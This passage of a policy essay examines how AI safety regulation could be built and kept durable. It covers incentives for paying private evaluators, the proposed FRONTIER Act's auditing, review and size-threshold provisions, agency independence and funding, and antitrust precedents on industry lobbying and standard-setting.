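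The experiment introduced all these changes together, so it can't show which ones mattered. They would also be harder to make in AI. A second team can check an auditor's reading by measuring emissions from the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors, but an evaluator embedded in a company is useful partly because it knows the company well. Duflo and colleagues knew of no government that had enacted such a fundamental reform.

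How the government rewards evaluators matters too. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments set safety targets and require developers to hire licensed private regulators, who would compete for the work. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge the risk of capture and discuss how public-private oversight failed with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. They draw more hopeful lessons from medical devices and British legal services.

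Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled how to pay these private regulators in *Both Eyes Open*. Doing the job well costs a regulator 1, and doing it badly costs nothing. Suppose developers behave safely only when they see that their regulator is good. If the government pays only for violations caught, a good regulator finds none and loses 1, while a careless one breaks even, so no regulator does the job well. If the government instead pays every regulator an amount g unless it missed unsafe behaviour, a good one earns g − 1 and a careless one earns nothing, so regulators earn more by doing the job well whenever g is more than 1.

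This penalty works only if the government can discover what a regulator missed. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar one. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unsafe and it had not warned of the problem.

Independent evaluators would reduce support for the rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" even though developers could choose their licensed evaluators. The evaluators might make up for some of the lost support, since they would have a reason to defend the law whichever developer was leading. But they would also have a reason to oppose cheaper automated tests.

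### Power to update the rules

Callander suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI, so that the agency can change the rules as it learns. The Senate's 60-vote requirement would make it hard for legislators to overrule the agency. But the industry might capture the agency, so Callander suggests creating a new one devoted to AI before the industry does serious harm.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and remove evaluators whose methods have become obsolete. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official, making them less independent than Callander has in mind. The rules could then change with each new president, as vehicle standards have. Companies that expect such reversals have less reason to invest in complying, so they would have less investment to protect by defending the rules.

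An agency also needs money and expertise. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, but Axios cites an Institute for Progress estimate that it needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan.

Scheduled review limits the agency's discretion by fixing when it must reconsider a rule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review limits such as those on mercury at least every eight years, and the stricter 2024 limits came out of such a review. A law that expired unless Congress renewed it would be riskier, because deadlock, which might otherwise prevent repeal, would let the law lapse.

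The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its coverage thresholds every two years but lets the agency only raise them. This protects smaller companies from a gradual expansion of the rules. But if dangerous models became much cheaper to train, only Congress could extend the rules to the companies training them.

### Lighter duties and public money for smaller firms

Under the FRONTIER Act, duties would grow with a developer's size. As Policy Gradients explains, a large developer would need an auditor to check that it followed its own framework, while only a very large one would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety practices were adequate. A very large developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said it would cover "the handful of companies" building the most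 powerful models but spare start-ups, according to Rep. Obernolte's office.

Scaling duties to company size gives up some safety, because a fast-growing company could build a dangerous model before the strictest checks applied to it. It also gives large developers less reason to defend the law, since their challengers face lighter duties. An AI law could follow the compromise Congress reached on toys by excusing small frontier developers from most paperwork but still requiring tests for the most serious dangers.

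The government could pay for those tests. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests a subsidy for smaller laboratories that use an automated testing tool. If those laboratories needed conventional outside evaluations instead, 20 a year would cost about €8 million at The Future Society's highest estimate. That is a small sum for a government, but more than half of the federal AI centre's current budget.

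In Kennard's model, such help can weaken other firms' support for a rule, but the state AI laws already have little support from other firms.

### Competition enforcement

Antitrust law can do little about lobbying. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers, and companies that petition the government still have broad protection.

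Companies have less antitrust protection when they manipulate a private body that writes standards than when they lobby the government. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing around electrical wires, packed a meeting of the association that publishes a widely adopted electrical code and voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust immunity for lobbying did not cover them. The precedent could matter for AI because the FRONTIER Act requires developers to build widely accepted industry practices into their frameworks. But the ruling came eight years after the vote, which is a long time in the AI industry.

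Governments can also misuse competition law. A developer that joined its rivals in a voluntary safety agreement would risk an antitrust investigation like the one carmakers faced after their deal with California.

Callander would go further and keep the richest parts of the AI industry in separate companies from the parts with many jobs and a popular message, so that no company had every source of political power. He does not estimate how much efficiency this separation would sacrifice. He hopes AI companies will compete in politics as well as in the market, because they would reveal useful information about the technology as they argued. Massachusetts legislators have seen something like this competition, with Anthropic and OpenAI taking opposite sides on independent evaluation. But the fights over methane and vehicle emissions suggest that a divided industry defends rules less effectively.
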